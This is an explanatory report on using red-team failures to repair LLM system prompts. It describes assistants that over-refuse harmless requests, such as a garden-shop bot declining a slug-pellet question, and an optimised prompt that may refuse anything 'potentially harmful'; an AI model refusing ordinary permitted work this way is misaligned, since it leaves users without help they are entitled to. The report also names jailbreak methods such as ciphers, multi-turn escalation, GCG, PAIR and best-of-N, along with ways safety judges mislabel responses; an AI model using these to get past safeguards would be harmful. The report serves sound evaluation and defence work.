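# Using red-team failures to build regression datasets and repair system prompts

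## What the loop is and the terms it needs

A system prompt is the set of instructions that a developer places before every conversation with a language model. Developers test the prompt by attacking their own systems with inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour. They collect the responses that broke the rules and use them to rewrite the prompt. Then they compare the new version with the old, release it if it does better, watch how the system behaves in use, and start again. Programs can now do most of this work, including the rewriting.

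### System prompts

Suppose a garden supply shop wants an assistant on its website. It rents access to a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and writes a page of instructions, called the system prompt, telling the model to answer questions about the shop's products, be brief, and never advise anyone on harming people or animals. Each time a customer types something, the shop's software sends the system prompt to the model ahead of the customer's text. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of the prompts in developers' code, found that 64% of the prompts consist of two messages, and that 96% of those pairs are a system message followed by a user message.

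Several parties can write such instructions. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes a chain of authority. The company that trained the model sets rules that nobody else may override, the business that deploys the model adds its own, and users who customise an assistant come last. Application developers are in the middle and can edit their own prompt but usually not the model.

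A developer who adds a safety paragraph to a system prompt is usually changing a document that is mostly about other things. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, sorted the text of 407 system prompts, most of them leaked and unverified, from 62 vendors. Their classifier put about 58% of the words under tools and protocols and about 5% under safety policy. These shares are rough, because the classifier was right on only 35 of 48 sampled passages.

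Changing the model itself takes training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps in each update of the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model on example responses, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. OpenAI then tests the update with evaluations, expert spot checks and a trial with a small number of users. A system prompt is only text, so an edit can take effect with the next request the software sends.

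In late April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and fed their doubts and anger, then responded with a quick fix and a slower one. It edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took around 24 hours even though that model needed no training. Willison (2025) posted leaked copies of the prompt from before and after the edit; the earlier one told the model to "adapt to the user's tone and preference". OpenAI traced the fault mainly to changes in training, so the prompt edit could reduce the problem but not remove its cause.

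Bad edits take effect just as fast. On 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok without authorisation, and the bot began giving a set response on a political topic. The company's statement appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Neumann and colleagues document that in July 2025 xAI deleted a line that encouraged politically incorrect claims, then added a similar one three days later.

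Models learn in training to put the system prompt above the user's message, but they aren't forced to obey it the way a computer is forced to run a program. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* that this learned priority can therefore fail by accident or under attack. When the researchers added more and more if-then rules to one prompt, up to 20, the pass rate of every model they tried fell towards zero. Those models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may cope better. Still, a loop that answers each failure with one more rule creates the same kind of buildup.

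### Probes, failures and two rates

A red-team probe is an input that a person or program writes to make the system misbehave during a test. A failure is a response that breaks the stated policy for that input, whether or not it harms anyone. One test prompt from Mu and colleagues sets up an assistant that writes only sales emails. A user who cannot cancel an Apple TV subscription asks it for a cold email to Apple's Tim Cook. One model wrote the email. The response was harmless, but it was a failure because the email was not a sales email.

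Automated scanners produce probes in bulk. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent* documents one such scanner, which starts from a stock of blunt requests sorted by risk: hate, sexual content, violence, and self-harm. A model's safety training may easily catch these requests, so the scanner disguises them. It can put a request into a cipher, change its tense, build up to it slowly over several turns, or plant it in material that the system reads while doing its job. Probes that exploit the same weakness form an attack family, so fifty different requests in the same cipher belong to one family.

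Human testers rely on expertise and creativity instead. Microsoft calls manual testing slow and expensive and presents its scanner as a way around both problems, but it also recommends that experts analyse what the automated tools find.

The usual summary of a test is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of probes that produce a failure. Something has to decide which responses count, and in most automated tests that is a judge, a model or classifier that labels each response as passing or failing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function J(R; P), equal to 1 if response R to prompt P meets the criteria for a successful attack and 0 if it does not. (Their J can also stand for human raters; below, "judge" means the automated kind.) For n probes,

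ASR = (1/n) × [J(R₁; P₁) + J(R₂; P₂) + … + J(Rₙ; Pₙ)]

If the garden shop sends 200 probes and the judge marks 30 responses as failures, the ASR is 15%. A stricter judge that marks 44 of the same responses gives an ASR of 22%, even though the assistant hasn't changed. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore distinguish J, which is only an approximation, from what a developer wants to know, such as whether an expert would rule that a response violates company policy.

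An ASR also depends on how many times the tester tries each probe. A probe that works 5% of the time will work at least once in ten independent tries about 40% of the time, so a tester who counts the best of ten will report a much higher rate than one who tries once. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) adds that an ASR applies to a single session and may not reproduce.

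An assistant that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so the developer also needs a second rate, the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests the assistant refuses. For example, a customer asks the garden shop which slug pellets will not poison a dog, and the assistant declines because the question mentions poison. If it declines 12 of 100 harmless questions, its over-refusal rate is 12%. Attack probes cannot reveal over-refusal, and Microsoft notes that its scanner's runs represent only adversarial users, so the developer has to find the harmless questions somewhere else.

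### The steps in order

Arize, which sells monitoring and evaluation software for AI applications, describes most of the loop in a walkthrough of its own product. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) adds the release rule and the monitoring.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Probe | The written policy, a list of risks, attack methods | A batch of probes |
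| 2. Record | The probes and the system with its current prompt | A log of every probe and response, with prompt and model versions |
| 3. Judge | The log and the policy | A pass or fail label for each response, often with a reason |
| 4. Human review | The labelled responses | Confirmed or corrected labels, and a note of the required behaviour |
| 5. Dataset | The confirmed cases, plus harmless requests | A golden dataset, divided by use |
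| 6. Optimiser | The current prompt, the failures and the feedback on them | One or more candidate prompts |
| 7. Comparison | Old prompt, new prompt, the same test cases for both | Two sets of scores and a list of cases whose result changed |
| 8. Release | The comparison and the release gate | A new prompt in service, or a decision to keep the old one |
| 9. Monitoring | Live conversations and user feedback | Complaints, shifts in refusal rates, suspicious exchanges |
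| 10. New probes | The findings from monitoring and the new prompt | The next batch for step 1 |

One probe from the garden shop's test is a request for a way to poison a neighbour's cat, written as a scene for a novel. The assistant complies. The judge marks the response as a failure and gives its reason. A reviewer agrees and records that the assistant should have declined and could have suggested a humane deterrent. The case is then part of the golden dataset, the set of examples whose labels and required behaviour people have confirmed.

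Review comes before building the dataset because a wrong label affects the later steps. If the judge had marked a sensible answer about slug pellets as a failure and nobody had noticed, the optimiser would have changed the prompt to prevent similar answers. Microsoft warns that its scanner's scoring can produce false positives and recommends reviewing the results before acting on them.

The developer then divides the golden dataset. Some cases go to the prompt optimiser, a program, usually driven by a language model, that proposes and tests new wordings. Others form the regression set, which the developer reruns after every change to check that repaired cases still pass. Zhou recommends mixing core tasks with earlier failures in this set, and running it whenever the model, the prompt template or the underlying documents change. The held-out set contains examples that nobody has used to write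 or choose the prompt. If a developer tests five candidate prompts on these examples and keeps the one that scores best, the examples are no longer held out, and that prompt's score on them will tend to be too high.

The release gate is the written rule for whether a new prompt may go into service. The garden shop's gate might require that every case in the regression set passes, that the ASR on held-out probes stays under 5%, and that over-refusal does not increase. Zhou wants such thresholds fixed because otherwise even well-designed tests may not influence decisions. After the last step, the loop returns to the first. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* likewise says that red teaming in general must be repeated, especially after a structural change to the application.

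### Two meanings of "regression"

To a software engineer, a regression is something that used to work and has broken. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, describe regression testing as a way to find changes between versions of a program and often to make sure that old bugs have not returned. Some makers of evaluation tools use the word more loosely. Arize's walkthrough includes a "regression dataset (failed evals)", in which a regression is any response that failed its evaluation, whether or not the system used to get it right.

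From here on, this report uses "regression" only in the engineers' sense of a case that passed under the old prompt and fails under the new one. The slug-pellet question is a typical example. The assistant answered it last week but declines now that the developer has added a rule against discussing poison. The cat-poisoning probe was an ordinary failure when it first got through, but if a new prompt fixes it and a later edit lets it through again, the later failure is a regression.

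Suppose a developer collects 20 failures, rewrites the prompt and reruns the same 20 cases. Because every case failed before, none can regress, so the rerun can show only improvement or no change, even if the new prompt has broken something elsewhere. To find regressions, the developer also needs cases that the old prompt handled correctly. Running each case several times helps too, since a model may respond differently to the same input and a single changed label can be due to chance.

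### Where the loop came from

Regression testing was already standard in software when Ma and colleagues argued that developers of language-model applications needed their own form of it, partly because providers can change an application's underlying model without notice. They also asked developers to track prompt versions, as programmers track versions of their code.

At that stage people still did the rewriting. *RETAIN* (Dixit, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that shows two models' outputs side by side and uses a language model to describe how they differ, so that a person can decide what to change in the prompt. In a 12-person study, participants found 165 errors with the tool and 86 with a spreadsheet. In a separate 15-minute task, those with the tool tried an average of 4.55 prompt edits, while those without it tried 2.6. The study is small, but it suggests that seeing the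 failures laid out helps people revise a prompt faster.

Automatic prompt optimisation, which treats prompt writing as an optimisation problem, developed alongside this work. Dixit and colleagues listed it as an emerging area and cited automated systems from 2022 and 2023. They also observed that few existing prompt tools, automated or interactive, met the needs of regression testing.

Later work connects these strands more closely. Zhou proposes that testers turn successful attacks into permanent regression tests, but reports no measurements and includes no optimiser in the framework. Patsakis and colleagues studied how much text changes between releases of commercial system prompts, and call versioning and regression tests natural controls. Arize's walkthrough adds an optimiser, a program that writes the next prompt using the failures that Microsoft's scanner provokes and the judge's labels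 and explanations.

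## One published run of the loop, with its numbers

Arize's walkthrough includes a worked example, with prompts and a score from before and after the rewrite. Arize sells the optimiser and chose the example, so the walkthrough shows the procedure but is not independent evidence that it works. The example uses Microsoft's scanner. In June 2026 Microsoft announced a private preview of its own optimiser, which can rewrite an agent's system prompt "guided by what failed" (Microsoft, 2026).

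### The procedure

The target was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with a short system prompt telling it to be helpful, polite, professional and concise. The code capped each response at 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words.

Microsoft's scanner supplied the probes. Arize reports 40 of them, ten in each of the scanner's four default risk categories, but one block of its code sets the number at five per category, which makes 20. Arize's sentence giving the figure of 40 appears almost word for word in Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent locally (preview)*, where it describes the default settings. However, Arize's *Trace Red Teaming Agent (Microsoft Foundry)*, a tutorial with nearly the same code, sets the number at ten per category, so 40 may well be right.

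During the scan, Arize's software recorded each probe and response, and a language model judge marked the response pass or fail depending on whether the assistant had refused. Arize then saved 20 failures as a dataset, describing them as probes that the model should have refused but did not. In Arize's outline of the loop, people annotate the failures at this point. Arize calls the 20 cases in this example "curated" but describes no human review.

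The optimiser worked through the twenty cases in batches of five. According to Arize's documentation, each batch produces one new version of the prompt, which the next batch starts from. The four batches therefore took the prompt from version 1 to version 5, the final version in the example.

Version 1 has two sentences and doesn't mention safety. Version 2 adds two rules, one against giving information that could harm others and one against helping with illegal or dangerous activities. Version 5 is several paragraphs long. It tells the model to refuse anything potentially harmful, illegal or unethical, to add a safety disclaimer, to respond to discriminatory language by promoting respect, and to decline to create or discuss "potentially harmful narratives". Arize introduces these texts as an example of what the versions might look like, so they may not be an exact record of one run.

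Finally, Arize ran the original and optimised prompts on ten attacks. The original failed on eight and the optimised prompt failed on none, which Arize reports as a rise in the safety score from 20% to 100%.

### What the scanner sent, and what counted as a failure

Arize says the new versions defend against academic framing, hypothetical scenarios, gradual escalation and few-shot examples (sample exchanges that lead the model to continue a pattern). The printed code would not test most of these defenses, because it gives the scanner a target but no attack strategies. According to Microsoft's how-to, the scanner then sends only direct requests, which Microsoft calls "the most naive method". Some direct requests might happen to have a hypothetical framing, but gradual escalation takes several turns and the developer would have to select it.

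Twenty failures is a lot for direct requests. If they all came from one scan, the model failed on at least half of 40 probes, or on every one of 20. In *Red-teaming a RAG app with the Azure AI Evaluation SDK*, Fox (2025), a developer at Microsoft, used the same scanner to test a shopping assistant for a fictional outdoor store. The scan included disguised requests as well as direct ones, and the ASR with GPT-4o mini was 0%.

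Fox's model ran on Microsoft's Azure service behind a content filter, which blocked many of the attacks, while Arize's code calls OpenAI's own service. Fox expected 0% on OpenAI's service as well, but did not test this.

The judges also differed, which could account for part of the gap. According to a Microsoft note on its safety evaluations, Microsoft's judge is a GPT-4o model that rates how severe the harmful content in a response is. Arize's judge looked for a refusal. Arize's *Refusal*, the documentation for an evaluator of this kind, states that it detects only whether the model declined, not whether it should have. If a probe asked for a cruel joke about a group of people and the model told a mild joke about traffic instead, a severity judge would probably pass the response, but a refusal judge could fail it. The demonstration's judge may have used different instructions, since its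 results are shown as "pass" or "fail" and the documented evaluator returns "refused" or "answered", but some of the 20 failures could still have been harmless responses.

Microsoft's scores could have served as a check, but with the code as printed, Microsoft's judge would have nothing to score. The scanner passes each probe to a function that the developer writes, which should return the assistant's response as text. In both the walkthrough and the tutorial, Arize's function calls the model but returns nothing. Arize's judge can still label the response because Arize's software records the call separately. Anyone copying the code would need to add the missing return statement.

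### Zero failures in ten

A system that fails on 10% of probes will pass ten independent probes in a row about 35% of the time. So a clean run of ten cannot show that the failure rate is zero, but it puts a limit on how high the rate is likely to be.

Let π be the chance that a probe produces a failure, and n the number of probes. If the probes are independent, each passes with probability 1 − π, and the chance that all of them pass is (1 − π)ⁿ. The higher π is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The upper bound, πᵤ, is the value of π at which the chance of a clean run has dropped to some small number α. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives it for small medical trials in which no patient has the side effect that the researchers are looking for:

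(1 − πᵤ)ⁿ = α, and therefore πᵤ = 1 − α^(1/n)

With α = 0.05 this is a one-sided 95% bound, because any failure rate above πᵤ would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. For ten probes, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, so Arize's result is compatible with a prompt that still fails on a quarter of such attacks.

| Probes run, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
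|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The garden shop's release gate required an attack success rate (ASR) under 5% on held-out probes. Ten probes with no successful attacks would meet that rule, but the shop would need 59 such results to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%.

For larger samples, the shortcut 3/n gives 3% for 100 probes and 1% for 300. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for drug-safety reviewers, recommends it for samples above 30. The guide also warns against concluding from zero detected events that a drug does not cause the suspected harm. It tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long.

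The formula assumes that every label is correct and that the probes are independent draws from the attacks the developer cares about. But a judge that misses harmful responses will also report zero failures. Ten requests from Arize's collected failures are hardly a random sample of what attackers try, and if several are for much the same thing, they provide less information than ten separate tests. The 26% is at best a bound for similar requests.

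Eight of the ten cases changed, all from fail to pass. If the new wording made no difference, each change would have been equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all eight being improvements would be 1 in 256. This is decent evidence that the new prompt did better on these ten cases, but very little evidence about how often it still fails.

### The choice of test cases

Arize ran the comparison on the failures it had collected, but does not explain how it reduced the 20 cases to ten. The optimiser used all four batches to reach version 5, so if the ten came from the same 20, it had already worked from every test case and the judge's feedback on it. A prompt can do well on such a test by covering those particular requests, and Arize reports no results on held-out attacks that would show whether the improvement carries over to others.

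The company's tools allow a better test. Arize's *Optimize a prompt* says that developers who run the optimiser from code can divide their data into a training part and a test part. Arize mentions "train/test datasets" when it introduces the demonstration, but the steps build only one dataset and show no split. Arize could have optimised on ten of the failures and tested on the other ten without running more probes. That would still have tested only requests of the same kind. Fox's "best guess" is that the harder, disguised attacks would defeat attempts to fix the problem through the prompt.

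The test contained only attacks, so a prompt that told the model to refuse every request would also have scored 100%. Version 5 may make the model refuse some harmless requests. It tells the model to refuse anything *potentially* harmful, which might include a customer's question about slug pellets, and its rule on narratives might stop a novelist from getting help with a detective story. Or the model might apply these rules sensibly and help with both. Arize reports no results on harmless requests, so its scores don't show whether version 5 refuses too much.

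Arize's own documentation is more careful, labeling the direction of the refusal score "neutral" because neither more nor fewer refusals are better in themselves. It also advises using the evaluator alongside others, such as one for correctness. The demonstration would have benefited a lot from a small additional test that ran both prompts on 100 harmless questions mentioning poison, weapons or crime and counted the refusals.

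### Two passes among cases chosen for failing

The original prompt's score of 20% is odd because it means two of the ten cases passed. If Arize picked all ten because they had failed, a system that behaved the same way twice would fail them all again and score 0%.

The cause may be regression to the mean, a statistical effect unrelated to software regressions. When people select cases for an extreme result and measure them again, the second result tends to be less extreme, because luck contributed to the first. For example, a probe that fails half the time has a 50% chance of entering the failure dataset and, if it does, a 50% chance of passing the next run.

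Suppose a developer sends 40 probes. Twelve always produce a failure, 16 do so half the time, and 12 never do. The developer collects the failures and reruns them with exactly the same prompt. On average, this happens:

| Kind of probe | Probes sent | Failures in the first run | Of those, failures in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Fails half the time | 16 | 8 | 4 |
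| Never fails | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 40 | 20 | 16 |

Four of the 20 collected failures now pass, so the safety score has gone from 0% to 20% with no change to the system. Meanwhile, four of the probes that passed the first time would fail if the developer reran them too. The ASR over all 40 is still 50%. The numbers here are invented to match Arize's 20%, but the effect is general. If pᵢ is the chance that probe i fails on any one run, and the runs are independent, then the expected failure rate among the collected cases on a rerun is approximately

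(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²) / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

The numerator is the expected number of probes that fail twice, and the denominator is the expected number that fail the first time. The ratio is 1 only if every probe that can fail does so every time.

Real models do respond inconsistently to some probes. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, repeating each request 20 times per model across four temperature settings. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label over the 20 runs. At a fixed temperature of 1.0, the highest tested, 13% to 24% changed label across five runs. Even at zero, where the model always picks the most likely next word,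 5% to 12% did.

Larsen also found that requests a model complied with more often tended to be less stable. A failure dataset collects requests the model has complied with, so it probably contains a disproportionate share of unstable cases. Larsen tested small models, and GPT-4o mini was not among them, so the percentages don't transfer directly to Arize's example.

Other causes could have produced the two passes. The prompt Arize scanned included the instructions "maintain a polite and professional tone" and "provide concise answers", whereas version 1 in the optimiser has the model respond "in a polite and friendly manner". Neither mentions safety, but a small change in wording can change the result in a borderline case. (Version 5 returns to the scanned prompt's "polite and professional tone", another sign that the printed versions may not all come from one run.) The judge may also have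 labelled similar responses differently. Microsoft warns that its own scanner's scores can vary from run to run, and for one of Larsen's models at temperature zero, at least 9 of the 81 requests that changed label did so only because of the judge.

A developer can separate these causes with fairly little work. Having the judge relabel the stored responses several times shows how much its labels vary. Rerunning the scanned prompt on the same cases adds the model's variation, and running version 1 alongside it shows whether the wording matters. Probes that fail in only some runs should stay in the dataset, since an attacker can try again.

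Arize did take the most important precaution by rerunning the original prompt on the test cases. If it had compared the new prompt with the first scan instead, it would have reported a gain from 0% to 100%, and a fifth of that gain would not have come from the rewrite.

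## Labelling responses with automated judges

An ASR depends on the judge's mistakes as well as its criteria. Developers can find out how often a judge is wrong by having people label some of the same responses, and can sometimes correct the ASR for those errors.

### Rules, classifiers and general models

The cheapest judge to run is an exact rule, usually a search for refusal phrases. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used one to test a method that makes audio models refuse harmful spoken requests. Its list includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "avoid", "As an" and "Hello!", and a response that contains any of these counts as a refusal. If the garden shop used this list, a helpful reply telling a dog owner to avoid pellets containing metaldehyde would count as a refusal. Instructions for poisoning a cat would also count as a refusal if they mentioned mistakes to "avoid".

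*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares a keyword rule and GPT-4 with the majority vote of three experts on 100 responses. Going by the published percentages, the experts found 62 responses harmless and 38 harmful. The keyword rule counted 33 of the harmless responses as successful attacks and missed 5 of the harmful ones. GPT-4, told to score each response from 1 to 10, also missed 5 harmful responses but counted only 3 harmless ones as successful attacks.

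Safety classifiers are models trained on labelled examples to recognise harmful responses. Researchers often use the HarmBench classifier, which is built on Meta's Llama 2. The training examples largely determine which responses a classifier labels harmful, so it may miss a breach of a house rule, such as the email to Tim Cook from an assistant meant to write only sales emails.

The third option is a general language model with a rubric, which is a set of written grading instructions. The developer can put the shop's own policy in the rubric. Some rubrics ask for a single verdict and others break the job into steps. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, describes several of these judges:

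| Judge | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase list | The response | Refused or not |
| HarmBench classifier | A description of the harmful behaviour, and the response | Yes or no |
| JailbreakBench (general model, one verdict) | The request and the response | Yes or no |
| StrongREJECT (general model, checks for refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the response is) | The request and the response | A score from 0 to 1, with 0 for any refusal |
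| JADES (general model, scores the answer to each part of the request) | The request, split into weighted sub-questions, and the response | A score from 0 to 1 |

With the last two, the developer also has to choose the score at which a response becomes a failure.

### Refusing and being harmless

A judge that looks only for refusals can fail a harmless response, like the mild joke about traffic in the earlier example. It can also pass a harmful response that includes a refusal. For example, if someone asks the garden shop's assistant how to poison a cat, the assistant might say it can't help but then name a substance and a dose.

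*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that checks for a clear refusal, decodes any ciphers, and then scores the response from 0 to 2 on how far it presents the harmful act as acceptable and, separately, on how much practical help it gives. In most categories a 2 on either score makes the response a violation, so a response that condemns an act but explains how to do it still fails.

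Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some of the success rates that the inventors of attacks had reported, partly because studies defined success differently. Some counted any response without a refusal, while others required a real attempt to answer or a response that achieved the harmful goal.

A developer running the loop needs both labels. The judge should count refusals on harmless requests to measure over-refusal, and check whether responses to attack probes broke the policy. Checking for policy violations can be harder than spotting violence. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are generally poor at finding safety problems in advice on regulated subjects such as finance, and better at finding explicit harms.

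### Five hundred responses labelled twice

Besides the phrase list, Lin and colleagues measured attack success with a small Mistral model that other researchers had trained on human labels. They then had people label 500 responses from five audio models, with and without the new defence, as safe or unsafe. The labellers did not know which model had produced a response, whether the defence was on, or how the judge had labelled it.

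| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 | 314 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 | 186 |
| Total | 274 | 226 | 500 |

The 43 harmless responses that the judge flagged are false positives, and the 3 harmful responses it passed are false negatives. The usual measures follow from the same table:

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Share of all responses with matching labels | 454/500 = 90.8% |
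| Precision | Share of flagged responses that are harmful | 183/226 = 81.0% |
| Recall, or sensitivity | Share of harmful responses that the judge flags | 183/186 = 98.4% |
| Specificity | Share of harmless responses that the judge passes | 271/314 = 86.3% |

The judge missed 3 of the 186 harmful responses, a false negative rate of 1.6%. Lin and colleagues report the rate as 3/500, but the 500 includes harmless responses, which cannot be false negatives.

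Some agreement is luck. People called 37.2% of the responses unsafe and the judge called 45.2% unsafe. Two raters who handed out labels at random in those proportions would still agree 0.372 × 0.452 + 0.628 × 0.548 = 51.2% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters covered:

κ = (0.908 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512) = 0.811

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.811 is good. But kappa doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives. Swapping the 43 and the 3 would leave kappa at 0.811, but the judge would then miss 19% of harmful responses.

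In all 43 false positives, the model clearly refused, then added related but harmless material, such as an explanation of the danger or a legitimate alternative. The garden shop's reviewer wanted the model to answer the cat-poisoning probe this way, by refusing and suggesting a humane deterrent. A judge that makes this error could label the repaired behaviour as a failure, and the optimiser would then try to remove it.

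Precision also falls as the system improves. Suppose the shop's new prompt cuts the true failure rate to 2%, and this judge labels 1,000 responses with the same sensitivity and specificity as before. It would catch all or nearly all of the 20 harmful responses, but it would also flag about 134 harmless ones, so only about 13% of its flags would be right. The measured ASR would be about 15%. Even a perfect assistant would fail the shop's 5% gate, because the judge flags 13.7% of harmless responses.

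### Correcting the judge's rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Let θ be the true share of harmful responses and p the share that the judge flags. The judge's flags consist of the harmful responses it catches and the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

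p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the audio responses this is (0.452 + 0.863 − 1) / (0.984 + 0.863 − 1) = 0.315 / 0.847, or 37.2%, which is the rate people found. The match is exact because both error rates came from the same 500 responses. The formula is useful when the judge labels a new batch that nobody has checked. If the judge flagged 30% of 1,000 new responses, the estimated true rate would be about 19%.

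That estimate is less certain than it looks, since the error rates are estimates too. The denominator of the correction is known as Youden's J, here 0.847. Lee and colleagues give the variance of θ as approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

where n is the size of the new batch, m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses that people labelled, and Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity. For the batch of 1,000, their method gives a 95% interval of about 14% to 24%. A developer who ignored the judge's errors would have reported 27% to 33%, a range that doesn't even overlap with the corrected one.

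The correction fails when the judge's labels are close to random. If they are completely random, sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, so J is zero and the formula divides by zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes this case. A J slightly above zero is nearly as bad because it magnifies errors. When J is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the judge's rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

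The formula also fails when the judge's error rates are different on the new responses. In a human-labelled set, the judge that Maple and colleagues used missed 16.4% of harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of harmless ones. In the benchmark itself, it flagged 18.65% of responses to attacks. With these numbers, the formula gives an impossible true rate of −42%. A judge that flags 37.9% of harmless responses and 83.6% of harmful ones must flag at least 37.9% of all responses. The judge must therefore have behaved differently in the benchmark, which used a different mix of prompts and systems. A dashboard that rounded the −42% up to zero would hide this problem and show a perfectly safe system. Maple and colleagues warn against treating their absolute rates as precise.

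### *A Coin Flip for Safety*

The best-known finding of *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is that safety judges do only slightly better than chance on responses to attacks. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and sent them to four open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They used five methods:

- direct requests, repeated many times
- GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply
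- GCG-REINFORCE, a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores to guide the search
- PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request
- best-of-N, which sends up to 10,000 slightly scrambled copies and keeps the response most likely to be harmful

Human labellers then rated responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 and above as harmful. A response with incorrect instructions could still count as harmful, because the labellers rated willingness to comply rather than accuracy. The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3.

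The paper gives the number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442. The first must be right, since the researchers labelled 2,370 responses and workers on a labelling service labelled another 4,272. The paper also swaps two percentages, describing 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the sample and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. Its description of the ratings confirms the mistake. The counts fall from level 1 to level 5, so the harmful responses, at levels 3 to 5, can't make up more than 60% of the sample.

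To test the judges' accuracy, the researchers picked 2,746 of the responses, half harmful and half harmless, so that guessing would score 50%. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. The average accuracy over all judges was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a caption.

Moving the threshold would not have helped much. For JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B, the chance that a random harmful response scored higher than a random harmless one ranged from 48% with GCG-REINFORCE to 64% with GCG. Combining judges didn't solve the problem either, because on some requests nearly all the judges gave the same wrong label.

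Errors of this kind can change which attack looks strongest. The researchers corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. In their main example, best-of-N had the highest rate before correction and the lowest after. An attack that tries thousands of times gives the judge thousands of chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags an average of one in 10,000 harmless responses, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 harmless responses. Developers who count a probe as successful after a single flag have the same problem, and the researchers suggest collecting several flagged responses per request.

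The main weakness of the study is its choice of responses. People labelled only those that a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT had flagged. This was reasonable, because most attack attempts end in an obvious refusal and labelling them all would have been very expensive. But it removed the easy cases, which lowers a judge's measured accuracy. If a judge correctly labels 900 plain refusals and half of 100 harder responses, its accuracy is 95% overall but 50% on the hard ones. StrongREJECT had also wrongly flagged every harmless response in the sample, so judges with similar weaknesses were bound to do badly. The study cannot show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed, and multiplying the number of flagged responses by precision does not account for them.

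"Coin flip" therefore fairly describes these judges on difficult responses from these models, but not judges in general. The difficult responses still matter a great deal to the loop, because a failure dataset consists entirely of responses that a judge has flagged, and people found only 22% of the flagged responses in this study harmful.

### Evidence for better judges

Mu tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses and got much better results. Five needed a general model, so Mu ran those five on the same recent 27-billion-parameter model to compare the methods rather than the models. The table shows the accuracy of three of the judges and, where Mu's text includes it, the share of harmless or failed responses that each counted as successful attacks.

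| Judge | Accuracy, first set | Accuracy, second set | False positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 92.3% | 95.2% | 5.8% and 3.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 89.5% | 93.0% | – |
| JailbreakBench | – | 85.5% | – |

The two judges that break the task into steps did best. Mu concludes that structure helps, which seems plausible because both used the same model as the single-verdict judges.

Mu's results differ most from those in *A Coin Flip for Safety* for StrongREJECT. Mu used the StrongREJECT rubric with a recent general model instead of the fine-tuned version, and neither of Mu's sets was built by selecting responses that one judge had flagged. The second set left out refusals, so it was not an easy test. However, 257 of its 330 responses were failed attacks, so a judge that always answered "failed" would have scored 78%. JailbreakBench's 85.5% looks less impressive beside that, and more than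 a third of that judge's flags were wrong.

Mu's sets are in English and come mostly from older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. JADES's developers also created the first set, which might favour their judge, but JADES also came first on the other set. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) found kappas of 0.81 to 0.84 between a judge and people on safe-or-unsafe labels in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi.

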